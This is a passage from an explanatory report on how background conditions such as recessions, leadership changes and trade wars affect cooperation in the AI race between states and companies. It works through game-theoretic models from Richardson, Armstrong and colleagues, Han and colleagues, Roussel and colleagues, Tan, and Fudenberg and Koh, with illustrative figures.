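# How economic, environmental and political conditions affect cooperation in the AI race

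## What an AI race is and what counts as a background condition

An AI race is a competition among states or companies to reach advanced AI first, in which taking precautions slows a competitor down. Advanced AI means systems able to do most of the intellectual work that people do, and the rivals expect whoever builds them first to gain a large lead in wealth or military power. Rivals can also cooperate, for example by warning each other of accidents or accepting limits on what they build. Whether they do depends in part on background conditions, which are circumstances that nobody arranged with AI in mind, such as an economic slump, a drought, a change of leader or a trade war. Scholars have long studied how such conditions affect war, trade and arms control. Very few have measured their effect on AI rivals, so most claims about it rest on evidence from other rivalries, laboratory experiments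 or models.

Two firms can compete hard without racing in this sense if the safer product also reaches the market sooner. Caution becomes a disadvantage when a test or a safeguard lets the other firm get ahead. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) gives an example from the car industry. After a self-driving Uber car caused a death in early 2018, commentators blamed its vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because an oversensitive one would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit.

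Governments face the same trade-off. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, who expected the United States to adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and the weapons' speed gave them an advantage. *Beyond Accidents and Misuse* (Kilian, 2024) describes how commercial and military competition also reinforce each other. Companies rush releases to stay ahead, and states put public money into AI for national security, which intensifies the commercial competition. An assessor still has to specify which rivals are in question because tight credit, for example, affects a start-up immediately but hardly affects a defence ministry.

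### The ladder of cooperation

Cooperation covers any mutual restraint or shared safety measure between rivals. Zwetsloot and Dafoe say that international norms and institutions require a sufficiently shared definition of the problem, consensus on where to draw lines, technical means of monitoring those lines, and the political means to punish a breach credibly. These requirements are roughly in order of difficulty.

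| Rung | What the rivals do | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Talks | Meet, or keep open a channel for reporting incidents | Willingness to speak |
| Shared safety work | Exchange test methods or findings about failures | A common definition of the problem |
| Declared limits | Promise not to cross a stated line | Agreement on where the line runs |
| Verified limits | Let the other side check that they keep the promise | Means of monitoring and a credible penalty |

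Verification is how one party checks that another is keeping an agreement. Pacing means slowing development so that safety keeps up with capabilities. A company that pauses alone is showing restraint, but pacing counts as cooperation only when rivals do it together.

The same condition can make one level of cooperation more likely and another less likely. Suppose a naval clash makes two governments fear each other more. They may open a hotline but refuse to let each other's inspectors into their data centres, so talks become more likely and verified limits less likely. This is largely because a government can open a channel in weeks without slowing its AI development, whereas a verified limit takes years to negotiate and slows whoever is ahead. The AI dialogue that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 is a step at the lowest level of cooperation and is not, by itself, evidence of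 progress on limits.

Companies within one country can be made to cooperate by a legislature that imposes the same rule on all of them and courts that enforce it, though Zwetsloot and Dafoe note that regulators often lack the money and competence to do this well. States have no such authority above them, but they have still cooperated closely at times, even tense ones. Zwetsloot and Dafoe cite the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty and the Montreal Protocol, but caution that such successes may be temporary.

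### Accident, misuse and structure

When Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote, most discussions sorted AI risks into misuse, where a person uses AI to do harm (for instance, by faking a video to disrupt an election), and accidents, where a system behaves in a way its makers did not intend. They objected that both labels focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, the culprit or the faulty machine. They added a third category, structural risk, which arises from the incentives and relations around a technology.

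They attribute a risk to an individual agent, such as an engineer or a criminal, if better behaviour by that agent would have removed most of the danger, and to the structure if someone else would soon have done much the same. They compare structural risk to an avalanche, where asking why the slope was so steep may be more useful than asking what set off the slide. They also mention the railways of 1914, which worked as designed and were not misused, but whose interlocking timetables forced governments into quick, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one reading, this helped turn defensive fears into a general war, though historians still dispute it.

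AI can have structural effects by changing relations between states. For example, if it helped one nuclear power find another's hidden submarines, both would have reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if no AI system took part in the fighting. Existing relations and incentives also affect decisions about AI, as they did at Uber. Background conditions work in this second way, through society's influence on the people who make those decisions.

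The three labels overlap. The Uber crash, for example, was an accident with structural causes. It is therefore more useful to ask how each label applies to an event than to assign the event to only one. Kilian later defined structural risk even more broadly, as the dynamics that arise when people develop and deploy advanced AI within a wider social and technical system, including chain reactions, incentives and imbalances of power. He also reports that some researchers think most AI risks are fundamentally structural. They may be right, but a term that covers nearly every risk is little help in working out how a particular condition, such as a recession, affects the AI race.

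### Causes, conditions and effects

A background condition is an economic, environmental or political circumstance that changes the incentives of people making a choice about AI but is not itself such a choice. People often confuse it with a direct cause of AI risk or an effect of AI on society. In the Uber case, the disabled brake was a direct cause of the death. The self-driving unit's poor market prospects were a background condition, because they put pressure on the engineers but did not themselves disable the brake. If self-driving cars had later put taxi drivers out of work, that would have been an effect of AI on society.

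Some conditions are harder to classify because AI helped cause them. In *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, Sam Clarke, working with Whittlestone, distinguished AI risks with structural causes from other risks that AI partly causes. Kilian starts from this distinction, calling the two categories "antecedent structural causes" and "antecedent AI system causes", and adds "deleterious feedback loops", in which each feeds the other. He admits that the sorting is something of a chicken-and-egg problem. For example, drivers who lose their work to AI may protest, and the protests may then change what a government dares to do about AI. One can handle this by using the date of the rivals' decision as the dividing line. Whatever already holds at that date is a background condition for the decision, even if AI helped cause it, and whatever the decision produces afterwards is an effect.

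Kilian's structural causes also include choices about AI, which are not background conditions. One of his main examples is the custom among developers of publishing their models openly. He also includes American restrictions on the sale of advanced chips to China, which he says created a black market in chips and sped up Chinese chip manufacturing. Those restrictions are moves in the race, whereas a tariff war that began over steel is a background condition, at least until one side extends its tariffs to chips.

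Some background conditions are lasting, such as two countries' dependence on each other's trade. A shock is a sudden change in a background condition, such as a financial crisis. Political volatility is change inside a state, such as a new leader or unrest, that makes a shift in its foreign policy possible, though a new leader may keep the old policy.

### Existential risk factors

Many people care about AI races because they fear an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord coined the term "existential risk factor" for something that raises the probability of such a catastrophe without being one itself. Tse (2018), in *Risks from Great Power Conflicts*, compares war between great powers to tobacco, which leads to many diseases but isn't one itself. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen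 (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, also use great-power war as an example, because such a war might end without threatening the species and still drive the combatants to develop or use weapons of mass destruction.

Ord's idea can be written as a subtraction. Let X be an existential catastrophe and f the level of the factor. The factor's potential to add risk is

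Pr(X | f at its extreme) − Pr(X | f at its present level).

To use invented figures, if the chance of catastrophe this century were 10% at the present level of tension between great powers and 14% at the worst plausible level, tension could add four percentage points. This subtraction is valid only if the two cases differ only in tension and its effects. Comparing tense decades with calm ones would mix in everything else that changed. Real shocks also tend to stop well short of the extreme, so the difference is an upper estimate for most of them. Ord allows that some variables raise risk over one part of their range and lower it over another, in which case the risk at the two ends is a poor guide to the risk in between.

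A background condition need not be a risk factor, and one that makes cooperation less likely may even lower the total risk. Suppose the chance of catastrophe is 5% if rivals agree on verified limits and 10% if they do not, and the chance that they agree is 40%. The overall risk is then 8%. A slump that cuts the chance of agreement to 30% raises the risk to 8.5%. But if the slump also reduces the laboratories' funding, so that an unrestrained race carries a 9% risk instead of 10%, the overall risk falls to 7.8%. These figures are again invented, and they show only that the effects on cooperation and on risk need separate estimates.

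Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen mostly trace influence the other way, from AI to society and then to catastrophe. But they also argue that a growing perception of an AI arms race could by itself obstruct international coordination and weaken the incentive to take precautions, whether or not anyone has good reason to fear a rival's success. This pathway is plausible, but they propose it in a position paper and don't measure it.

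### The terms of the game

Explaining how a condition changes an AI race requires some account of what each side gains by racing. Such accounts usually use terms from game theory. An equilibrium is a set of strategies in which no player can gain by changing only its own. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, though both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. In a trust dilemma, also called a stag hunt, each side prefers to cooperate if the other cooperates and to defect if the other defects. In an AI race, defecting means continuing to race. The payoffs below are for one of two identical rivals.

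| What happens | Prisoner's dilemma | Trust dilemma |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 3 | 3 |
| Only this side races | 4 | 2 |
| Only the other side races | 0 | 0 |
| Both race | 1 | 1 |

The two games differ only in the payoff from racing alone. When racing alone gives 4, each side does better by racing whatever its rival does, so the only equilibrium is that both race and get 1. When racing alone gives 2, there is a second equilibrium in which both hold back and get 3. Which equilibrium they reach depends on what each side expects the other to do. With these payoffs, a side does better to hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to hold back.

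This is relevant to Kilian's view that trust, power and incentives drive structural risk. Better relations could change the outcome of a trust dilemma by making each government more confident of the other's restraint. They would not change the outcome of a single-round prisoner's dilemma, because a government certain of its rival's restraint would still gain by racing. Kilian's scheme is conceptual and includes no estimates, so it can help identify possible effects but not measure their size.

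The discount factor is the weight, between 0 and 1, that a player gives to the next period's payoff; a high discount rate means a low discount factor. It matters when rivals meet repeatedly, because if one side races today, the other may never hold back again. If that is the penalty, holding back in the prisoner's dilemma above is worthwhile once the discount factor reaches one third. A leader who expects to lose office within the year may well have a discount factor below that.

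The hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that a disaster occurs, given that none has occurred yet. A steady hazard of 2% a year adds up to about 18% over ten years. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) uses the term in a model of economic growth under transformative AI. In one scenario, the hazard of extinction rises with consumption, so faster growth also brings more danger. The effect of heavier discounting in that model is not obvious, because it reduces the weight of both later extinction and later riches. The model has a single planner who decides whether to build the technology, and no rivals, so it is relevant to how much danger a society would accept but hardly at all to whether competitors would restrain each other.

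### Why the same condition can work both ways

Most background conditions change several of these quantities at once, so their effect on cooperation is hard to predict, and a convincing case can be made that they help or that they hurt. A slump leaves less money for the race, which should make a joint slowdown easier to accept. It may also make the prize of rapid growth look larger and lead leaders who fear for their jobs to focus on the short term. Studies of slumps and rivalry between states have produced conflicting findings. A drought could give two governments a shared problem to work on or something new to fight over.

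It helps to commit to the details before looking for evidence. An assessment goes in this order:

1. Name the rivals, the rung of the ladder and the period in question.
2. Describe the condition, how far it departs from its present level, and whether it is a shock or a lasting feature.
3. Choose a model of the race that fits those rivals.
4. Decide which parameters of the model the condition changes, and in which direction.
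5. Weigh the evidence for that kind of condition, noting whether each finding comes from AI competition, from another rivalry, from a laboratory experiment or from a model.
6. Estimate the size of the effect as a range.
7. Check the result against past cases, and see how small a change in the assumptions would reverse its sign.

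## Choosing a model of the race

The choice of model largely determines which background conditions can matter. If a model has no term for the cost of development, it cannot show how a recession would change the race. The main models range from a pair of equations for nations building up arms to a game between two AI companies, which two economists published in September 2026. The models' builders did not fit them to data on AI rivals, so the results show what would follow from certain assumptions. Most of the numbers in the examples are invented to illustrate the arithmetic.

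### Richardson's arms race equations

The British scientist Lewis Fry Richardson began describing arms races with equations around the end of the First World War. Let x and y be the levels of arms in two nations. In the notation of *The impact of hostility on the stability of an arms race model*, they change over time as follows:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The constants k and l measure each nation's fear of the other's arms. The constants a and b measure the economic burden of each nation's own arms, which slows further arming. A grievance, g or h, makes a nation arm even if its neighbour has no weapons. The nations make no choices and have no payoffs, because each only reacts to existing arms.

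Suppose the two nations are identical, with k = 0.4, a = 0.5 and g = 1. Their arms stop growing when 0.4x − 0.5x + 1 = 0, which gives a level of 10. In general the level is g/(a − k). If the burden a falls from 0.5 to 0.45, the level doubles to 20. If the grievance g rises by half to 1.5 instead, the level rises by half to 15.

The burden has such a large effect here because it is only slightly greater than the fear. If fear were weaker, at k = 0.1, the same fall in the burden would raise the level only from 2.5 to about 2.9. If the burden fell to 0.4 while fear stayed at 0.4, arms would grow without limit. An assessor who uses these equations therefore needs to know how close a rivalry is to that point, which is hard to measure.

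In these equations, a temporary shock also has less effect than a lasting change. After the burden falls to 0.45, arms rise slowly from 10 toward the new level of 20. If the constants are yearly rates, the remaining gap shrinks by about 5% each year, so arms would have reached only about 11 if the burden recovered after two years.

In Richardson's equations, x and y could stand for each nation's spending on computing power in an AI race. A recession would then increase the burden of spending, and a territorial dispute would increase the grievance. But the equations don't include a finish line, a prize or a disaster, and they don't distinguish spending on careful development from spending on reckless development. Richardson checked them against the armaments of the European alliances before 1914, and later tests on other conflicts have been less encouraging. They are best suited to rough estimates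 of how much rivals will spend.

### Skimping on safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) added a finish line and the risk of disaster. In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

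Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the others. A team does not care who wins if e = 0, and thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e = 1.

A team that trims its safety level slightly is more likely to win, but its victory is also more likely to end in disaster. When no team knows any capability, including its own, the gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en). This gives the model's best-known formula:

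Probability of disaster = 1 − µ/(en) if µ < en, and 0 otherwise.

The parameter µ measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. With two teams, µ = 1 and full enmity, the probability of disaster is 50%. Reducing enmity to 0.75 lowers it to 33%, and at 0.5 it is zero. With five teams and full enmity, it is 80%. A high µ makes the race safer because a team gains little by cutting corners, but Armstrong and colleagues think that the technology largely determines µ and that policy can do little about it.

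In this model, disaster is always least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. With two teams, full enmity and µ = 2, the probability of disaster is zero in that case, 33% if each team knows only its own capability (private information), and 42% if every team knows all capabilities (full information). A leading team that can see a rival close behind cuts its safety to stay in front. When enmity and µ are both low, however, full information can be safer than private information.

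A background condition can change the level of enmity, as when a trade war makes each government resent the other's success more. It can also change the number of teams, for example if cheap credit funds new laboratories. More teams usually make the race more dangerous, except when µ is high and teams know only their own capabilities. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win when it has more rivals.

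Payoffs in the model are relative, with success fixed at 1 and disaster at 0, so there is no separate term for how bad a disaster would be. A worse disaster instead lowers e, because losing to a rival is less bad by comparison, and teams take more care.

Armstrong and colleagues leave out time. Each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do, a simplification shared by Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's 2026 model of competing developers. Since nobody can punish a team for choosing a low safety level, the Armstrong model cannot show whether an agreement would hold.

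### Imitation among developers

Small companies may copy whatever seems to work for their competitors instead of calculating a best strategy. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) builds a model on this idea. Developers race in pairs over W rounds, and each chooses in every round whether to work safely or unsafely. Safe work costs c, while unsafe work costs nothing extra and goes s times as fast (s now stands for speed). Each round brings a benefit b, which the pair split according to speed, and whoever finishes first also takes a large prize B.

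A developer that is always unsafe has a probability p_r of a setback that wipes out its gains. In each round, others may also discover its unsafe work, in which case it earns nothing for that round. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and others start safely and then copy their opponent's previous move. Over time, developers tend to adopt the strategies of those who earn more.

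The result depends on how close the finish is. In a short race, the prize is worth far more per round than the ordinary benefit, so b hardly matters. Two safe developers each expect half the prize. Two unsafe ones finish s times as fast but keep their winnings only with probability 1 − p_r. All of them would therefore do better by being safe if

p_r > 1 − 1/s.

Safe practice needs a higher risk than this to spread, because an unsafe developer paired with a safe one takes the whole prize. The average winnings of an unsafe developer over both kinds of opponent are then three times as large, relative to a safe developer's, as speed alone would make them. Safety spreads by imitation only if

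p_r > 1 − 1/(3s).

If unsafe work is one and a half times as fast, these thresholds are 33% and 78%. Below 33%, unsafe practice spreads and developers earn more from it. Above 78%, safe practice spreads without regulation. In between, unsafe practice spreads even though all developers would earn more if they were all safe. Han and colleagues recommend regulating safety in a short race only in this middle range. When more than two developers compete in each race, the middle range grows and the range where safe practice spreads by itself disappears.

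In a long race, ordinary income matters more than the distant prize, and safe practice usually spreads. Han and colleagues also find conditions in which regulators should encourage more risk-taking. This advice needs caution because they measure social welfare by the developers' average earnings, which leaves out harm to bystanders from unsafe products.

In the model, a slump in sales of today's AI products would lower b, the ordinary benefit. With a prize of B = 10,000 and b = 4, the prize and the ordinary benefit carry equal weight in a race of 2,500 rounds. If b fell to 2, this would happen at 5,000 rounds, so some races that used to behave like long ones would behave like short ones. Cuts to a regulator's budget would lower the chance of discovery, which matters mainly in long races. The assumption that competitors imitate each other is reasonable for dozens of start-ups watching each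 other, but much less so for two governments. Experimenters have also tested how people behave in an idealised version of the race.

### Two states that can race or pause

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (preprint, May 2026), Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues study two states deciding whether to race towards superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human performance in nearly every economically relevant field. A state that pauses has a safety level of 1, while one that races has a safety level of 0.85, so a racing state's victory carries a 15% chance of catastrophe. They base the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, which they warn are very uncertain.

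A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival wins safely, where W is now the winner's advantage. A catastrophe costs both states C. Unlike in Armstrong and colleagues' model, C has its own term and can be larger than the value of winning. Let P be a state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. It depends on the state's lead Δ and on σ, which measures technological uncertainty:

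P = 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

Racing against a state that has paused improves the odds by an amount that depends on B = (1 − s)/σ, where s is the safety level of a state that races. Comparing the expected payoffs gives two thresholds. A state will pause if its rival also pauses when

C ≥ [W/(1 − s)] (1 − e^(−B)) (1 − P) − 1.

It will pause even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW/(1 − s)] (e^B − 1) (1 − P) − 1.

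For two equally capable states, the formulas give these values of C:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pauses if the rival pauses | Pauses even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| W = 0.7, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |
| W = 1, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |

In the first row, both states race if they think a catastrophe would be less than 1.6 times as bad as a safe win would be good. If they think it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause. Between those thresholds, they are in a trust dilemma. A smaller winner's advantage lowers both thresholds, and so does greater uncertainty, because cutting corners then improves a state's odds less.

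A large lead can discourage the trailing state from pausing. With W = 1, σ = 0.1 and a lead of 0.3, the leading state has a 95% chance of winning if both make the same choice, and it will pause whatever its rival does. But the trailing state will race unless it puts the cost of catastrophe above about 3.9, because racing while the leader pauses is its best chance to catch up. A slump that sets back only one state could therefore make that state less willing to pause and its rival more willing.

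Background conditions can enter the model through the lead, the winner's advantage and beliefs about C. Roussel and colleagues argue that perceived C is rising, citing open letters, opinion polls, the first AI safety summit and the founding of national AI safety institutes. This evidence shows that more people are worried, but it includes no figure to compare with 1.6. A government can also share the public's alarm and still doubt that its rival would pause.

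The states in this model choose only once, so neither can cheat on an agreement or punish the other later. Thresholds for repeated games address that problem. In June 2026, RAND, an American research institute, modelled the contest between the United States and China as a sequence of games. The payoffs for a joint pause assume that one of the states still builds superintelligence, but safely, so the model fits a delay for safety work better than a permanent ban.

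### Deploying before a rival does

Some rivals may think that whoever comes second gets nothing. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states deciding whether to deploy artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do all human cognitive work. The first to deploy pays a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and yields a value V, of which the follower gets a share S. Otherwise both suffer a catastrophe that costs each of them D. Their expected payoffs are:

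Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines. When a state compares leading with following, the term cancels, and it prefers to lead once V exceeds

V_P = I/[(1 − 2S)π].

Tan compares this trigger with the value at which leading pays for itself once the leader counts its own losses in a catastrophe:

V_S = [I + (1 − π)D]/[(1 − S)π].

Suppose deployment costs 8, the system has an 80% chance of being safe and the follower gets nothing. Each state will then deploy once AGI is worth more than 10. If a catastrophe would cost each side 20, deployment pays for itself only above 15. Between 10 and 15, a state deploys at an expected loss because following would be even worse. Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a catastrophe would cost 100, the range extends from 10 to 35. (Tan's formula for the width has its two terms the wrong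 way round, but this does not affect the finding.)

Tan concludes that a "warning shot", meaning a serious but survivable AI disaster, would not slow the race unless it led to new rules. Such a disaster might convince both states that D is larger, but D does not affect the trigger unless each state thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. In that case the disaster could even speed up the race, because deploying first would also look like a way to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose a state gives itself an 80% chance of deploying safely and its rival 75%. Its trigger falls to 8.75 when D is 20 and to 3.75 when D is 100.

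A background condition can affect the race by changing what the follower gets. If a treaty gave the follower a quarter of the value, the trigger in the example with D = 20 would rise from 10 to 20, eliminating the suicide region. A recession could raise the cost of deployment. If more expensive capital raised that cost from 8 to 12, the trigger would rise from 10 to 15. Tan also considers a financial penalty for deploying an uncertified system, but the penalty would have to be twice D to fully correct the leader's incentives, and Tan accepts that nobody could post that much collateral against global ruin.

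Tan presents the model as a continuous-time game in which the value of AGI fluctuates, but derives the thresholds by comparing payoffs at a single moment. The model does not calculate how long a state should wait to learn more about safety. It also leaves out any effect a state's restraint has on its rival, and this omission turns out to be decisive.

### Pacing development over time

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, ask when two profit-seeking companies would slow down without a government forcing them to. They wrote it after Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, called in September 2026 for developers to pace frontier AI development. They think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

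At every moment, each company chooses a development speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (a race). Safety research and institutions advance at a constant speed g, also between 0 and 1, which is unrelated to the g that stands for grievances in Richardson's model. If the more advanced company's capability gets ahead of safety, both companies face a hazard of disaster, which may grow as the gap widens. A disaster would permanently end both companies' profits. Before any disaster, a company's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate β.

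The companies pace if they advance together at the same rate as safety. If one is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up. Whether they race or pace depends on the effective hazard. If the actual hazard is constant, the effective hazard equals it. If the actual hazard rises as capability gets further ahead of safety, the effective hazard is the constant rate at which racing from the safety line would be worth the same as it is under the rising hazard.

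| Effective hazard | What Fudenberg and Koh find |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Racing is an equilibrium, and permanent pacing is not |
| Between the two cutoffs | Racing and pacing are both equilibria |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is an equilibrium, and constant racing is not |

The lower cutoff is the extra profit growth the companies get when both race instead of pacing. If the hazard is smaller than this, racing is worth the danger for both companies. The upper cutoff applies to a company that is ahead of a rival who will race whatever happens. If the company slows down for a while, it avoids the hazard but gives up profit growth of (1 − g)α, so it gains by slowing down alone when the hazard is larger than that loss. Between the cutoffs, pacing is better for both, but a company that expects its rival to race will race too.

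Suppose α = 2, β = 1 and the hazard is a constant 0.4 per unit of time. If safety advances at half the maximum speed of development, the cutoffs are 0.5 and 1, and the companies race. If it advances at 0.7 of that speed, the cutoffs fall to 0.3 and 0.6, and the companies may race or pace. At 0.85 of that speed, the cutoffs are 0.15 and 0.3, and constant racing is no longer an equilibrium. A background condition that affects funding for safety research could therefore change the outcome even if it didn't change the companies' budgets.

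Patience also helps, but only if the hazard rises during the race, because a company with a low discount rate then gives more weight to the greater dangers that come later. If the hazard is constant, the discount rate does not affect the cutoffs, so a crisis that makes leaders more short-sighted will not necessarily make them race.

Whether the companies race also depends on how far ahead of safety their systems are at the start. Systems already ahead of safety remain dangerous during a pause. If safety is too far behind, the drawbacks of waiting for it outweigh the benefits, so companies that would have paced had they started level with safety keep racing.

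Fudenberg and Koh also consider a lag between building a model and deploying it, when rivals cannot see the model. A company that secretly races during a lag of length L builds a lead of (1 − g)L before the other can respond. Between the cutoffs, pacing lasts only if the lag is short enough, provided the hazard never reaches the upper cutoff. With α = 2, β = 1, g = 0.5 and a discount rate of 3, the longest lag that allows pacing is about 0.2 units of time at a constant hazard of 0.7, and about 0.6 at 0.9. Outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the lag by reporting on models before their release.

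The model has no direct cost of development, so it cannot represent the effect of a credit squeeze on the companies' spending. Safety advances at the same speed whatever the companies do, and no third company can enter while the other two pace. Fudenberg and Koh count only lost profits as the harm from a disaster, but they note that companies that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to pace.

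### Why greater danger has different effects

Tan finds that a worse shared catastrophe widens the range of conditions in which rivals race at a loss, while Fudenberg and Koh find that a greater shared hazard makes pacing easier to sustain. These findings conflict less than they appear to. In Tan's basic model, a worse catastrophe means that more deployments have an expected loss, but it does not make anyone deploy who would otherwise have held back, because the trigger for deployment stays the same.

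The two models also differ in that Tan increases the harm from a catastrophe, while Fudenberg and Koh increase its likelihood. Cutting the chance of a safe system from 80% to 50% in Tan's model raises the trigger in the example from 10 to 16, because a prize that may well be unusable is less worth winning. A higher likelihood of catastrophe discourages racing in both models.

The models differ mainly in what happens if one side holds back. Tan assumes that the rival deploys anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe, and that nobody can undo the deployment, so restraint provides no protection. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a leading company can lower the hazard by pausing, and can resume if its rival does not cooperate.

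A small change to Tan's model shows how much depends on this. Suppose that when a state holds back, there is a probability q that nobody deploys and both states get zero. If the follower's share is also zero, the trigger becomes

[I + q(1 − π)D]/π.

With q = 0, the formula gives Tan's result, and D has no effect. With q = 0.5, the trigger rises from 12.5 to 22.5 as the harm from a catastrophe rises from 20 to 100. So greater danger discourages racing even if restraint has only a moderate chance of preventing a deployment. With q = 1, the formula is Tan's formula for a nuclear standoff, where a state that does not strike first survives.

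The prize matters because it determines how much a state loses by waiting. In Tan's model, the follower gets almost nothing. If it received half the value, no prize would be large enough to make leading better than following. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company that falls behind keeps earning profits and can catch up, so both companies have something to protect.

Better information about a rival is likely to help when there is still time to react to it, but may do harm when there is not. Fudenberg and Koh's companies can pace at an intermediate hazard because each can see the other speed up and respond. Tan expects monitoring to calm a race early on but to start a sprint near the end, when the trailing state learns that it is about to lose. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams cannot respond at all, so knowing how close a rival is only tempts them to cut safety.

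Fudenberg and Koh's model seems better suited to a recession or a change of government whose effects last several years, because its assumptions are closer to present conditions, in which companies release one AI system after another and those behind the leader still find customers. Tan's model fits a crisis just before a deployment that both sides believe will settle the race. People disagree about whether such a moment will ever come, so an assessor who cannot rule it out should run both models of the race and report both results.

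| Question | Model | Where a condition enters | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much will rivals spend as budgets or grievances change? | Richardson's equations | Burden, fear, grievance | A prize and a disaster |
| Will teams cut safety as enmity or their number grows? | Armstrong and colleagues | Enmity, number of teams, information | Responses over time |
| Will safe practice spread among many developers? | Han and colleagues | Ordinary income, prize, chance of discovery | Harm to bystanders |
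| Will two states pause, and which one is more likely to refuse? | Roussel and colleagues | Lead, winner's advantage, perceived cost of catastrophe | Cheating and punishment |
| Will a state deploy early if second place is worthless? | Tan | Follower's share, cost of deployment, beliefs about the rival's safety | Any influence of restraint on the rival |
| Can two companies keep to a safe pace for years? | Fudenberg and Koh | Speed of safety progress, discount rate, deployment lag | Development costs and new entrants |

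## Putting a background condition into the model

To use a model of the race, an assessor has to decide which of its numbers a slump or an election would change. Most conditions enter at one or more of six points: the prize for winning, the cost of racing, the weight on the future, the perceived hazard, beliefs about the rival, and the ability to verify. The race models have their own symbols for these, but four payoffs are enough to show how the translation works. Let R be what each side gets when both hold back, T (for temptation) what it gets from racing alone, S what it gets from holding back alone, and P what it gets when both race. (P and S had other meanings in some of the race models.)

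| Entry point | A condition that might change it | What changes in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Prize for winning | A trade war that would shut the loser out of the winner's market | T rises, S falls |
| Cost of racing | Dearer credit or electricity | T and P fall |
| Weight on the future | A leader who is likely to lose office | The discount factor falls |
| Perceived hazard | An industrial disaster that makes people warier of new technology | T, P and S fall |
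| Beliefs about the rival | A border clash | The rival seems less likely to hold back |
| Ability to verify | A spy scandal that puts an end to inspections | Cheating takes longer to detect |

A slump that hurts both sides affects the choice between racing and holding back only if it hurts a side more in one case than in the other. If it takes the same amount off all four payoffs, or halves all four, neither side has any new reason to race or to hold back.

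### How much the future has to count

Suppose two rivals play a prisoner's dilemma every year, with T = 5, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0. The textbook chapter *Repeated Games* uses these payoffs for two firms that can bid high or low. Suppose also that if either side races, both race forever afterwards. With a discount factor δ, a side that always holds back gets R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). A side that races gets T this year and P in every later year, which adds up to T + δP/(1 − δ). Holding back is at least as good when

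R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ).

Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ and rearranging gives the threshold:

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

The numerator is the one-year gain from racing. The denominator is that gain plus the yearly loss once both sides race. With the payoffs above, the threshold is 2/4, or 0.5.

This threshold depends on the prize and the cost of racing. If a bigger prize raises T from 5 to 6, the threshold rises to 0.6. If more expensive electricity lowers the payoff of any side that races by 0.5, T falls to 4.5 and P to 0.5, and the threshold falls to 0.375. Rivals with a discount factor of 0.55 could cooperate in the original game and with more expensive electricity, but not with the bigger prize.

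The threshold also depends on how long the punishment lasts. Few governments would end cooperation permanently because of one breach. If both sides race for only two years after a breach and then hold back again, the discount factor has to be at least 0.62. If they race for only one year, it has to be 1, so any impatience makes cheating worthwhile.

A leader's hold on office affects the discount factor. Suppose a leader discounts at 0.9, faces a chance q of losing office each year, and puts no value on anything that happens afterwards. The effective discount factor is then 0.9(1 − q). At q = 0.1 it is 0.81, which is above the threshold of 0.5, so cooperation can last. At q = 0.5 it is 0.45, so cooperation fails. Cooperation fails whenever the yearly chance of losing office is above about 44%, which few leaders face for long.

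This calculation exaggerates the effect for leaders who care about their country or party after they leave office. But it also leaves out the effect on the rival. If the rival expects a new leader to abandon the agreement, it has less future cooperation to lose by cheating now. Its discount factor also falls from 0.9 to 0.45, even if its own government is perfectly secure. Instability in one state can therefore make both less restrained, provided that a successor would abandon the agreement. Evidence on leadership change is needed to tell how often new leaders do so.

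### Why patience can delay an agreement

The repeated game starts with an agreement already in place. Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, pointed out that states first have to agree on terms, and that caring more about the future can make this harder. A state that expects to live with a deal for decades has good reason to hold out for a better one.

In Fearon's model, two states bargain over two possible deals, each of which favours one of them. Each holds out until the other gives in, and both pay a cost for every year without an agreement. Let x be the first state's yearly payoff from the deal it prefers, y its payoff from the other deal, c₁ and c₂ the two states' yearly costs of having no agreement, and r the discount rate. If the states don't settle at once, the average wait is

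(x − y)/(r[1 + c₁ + c₂ − (x − y)]).

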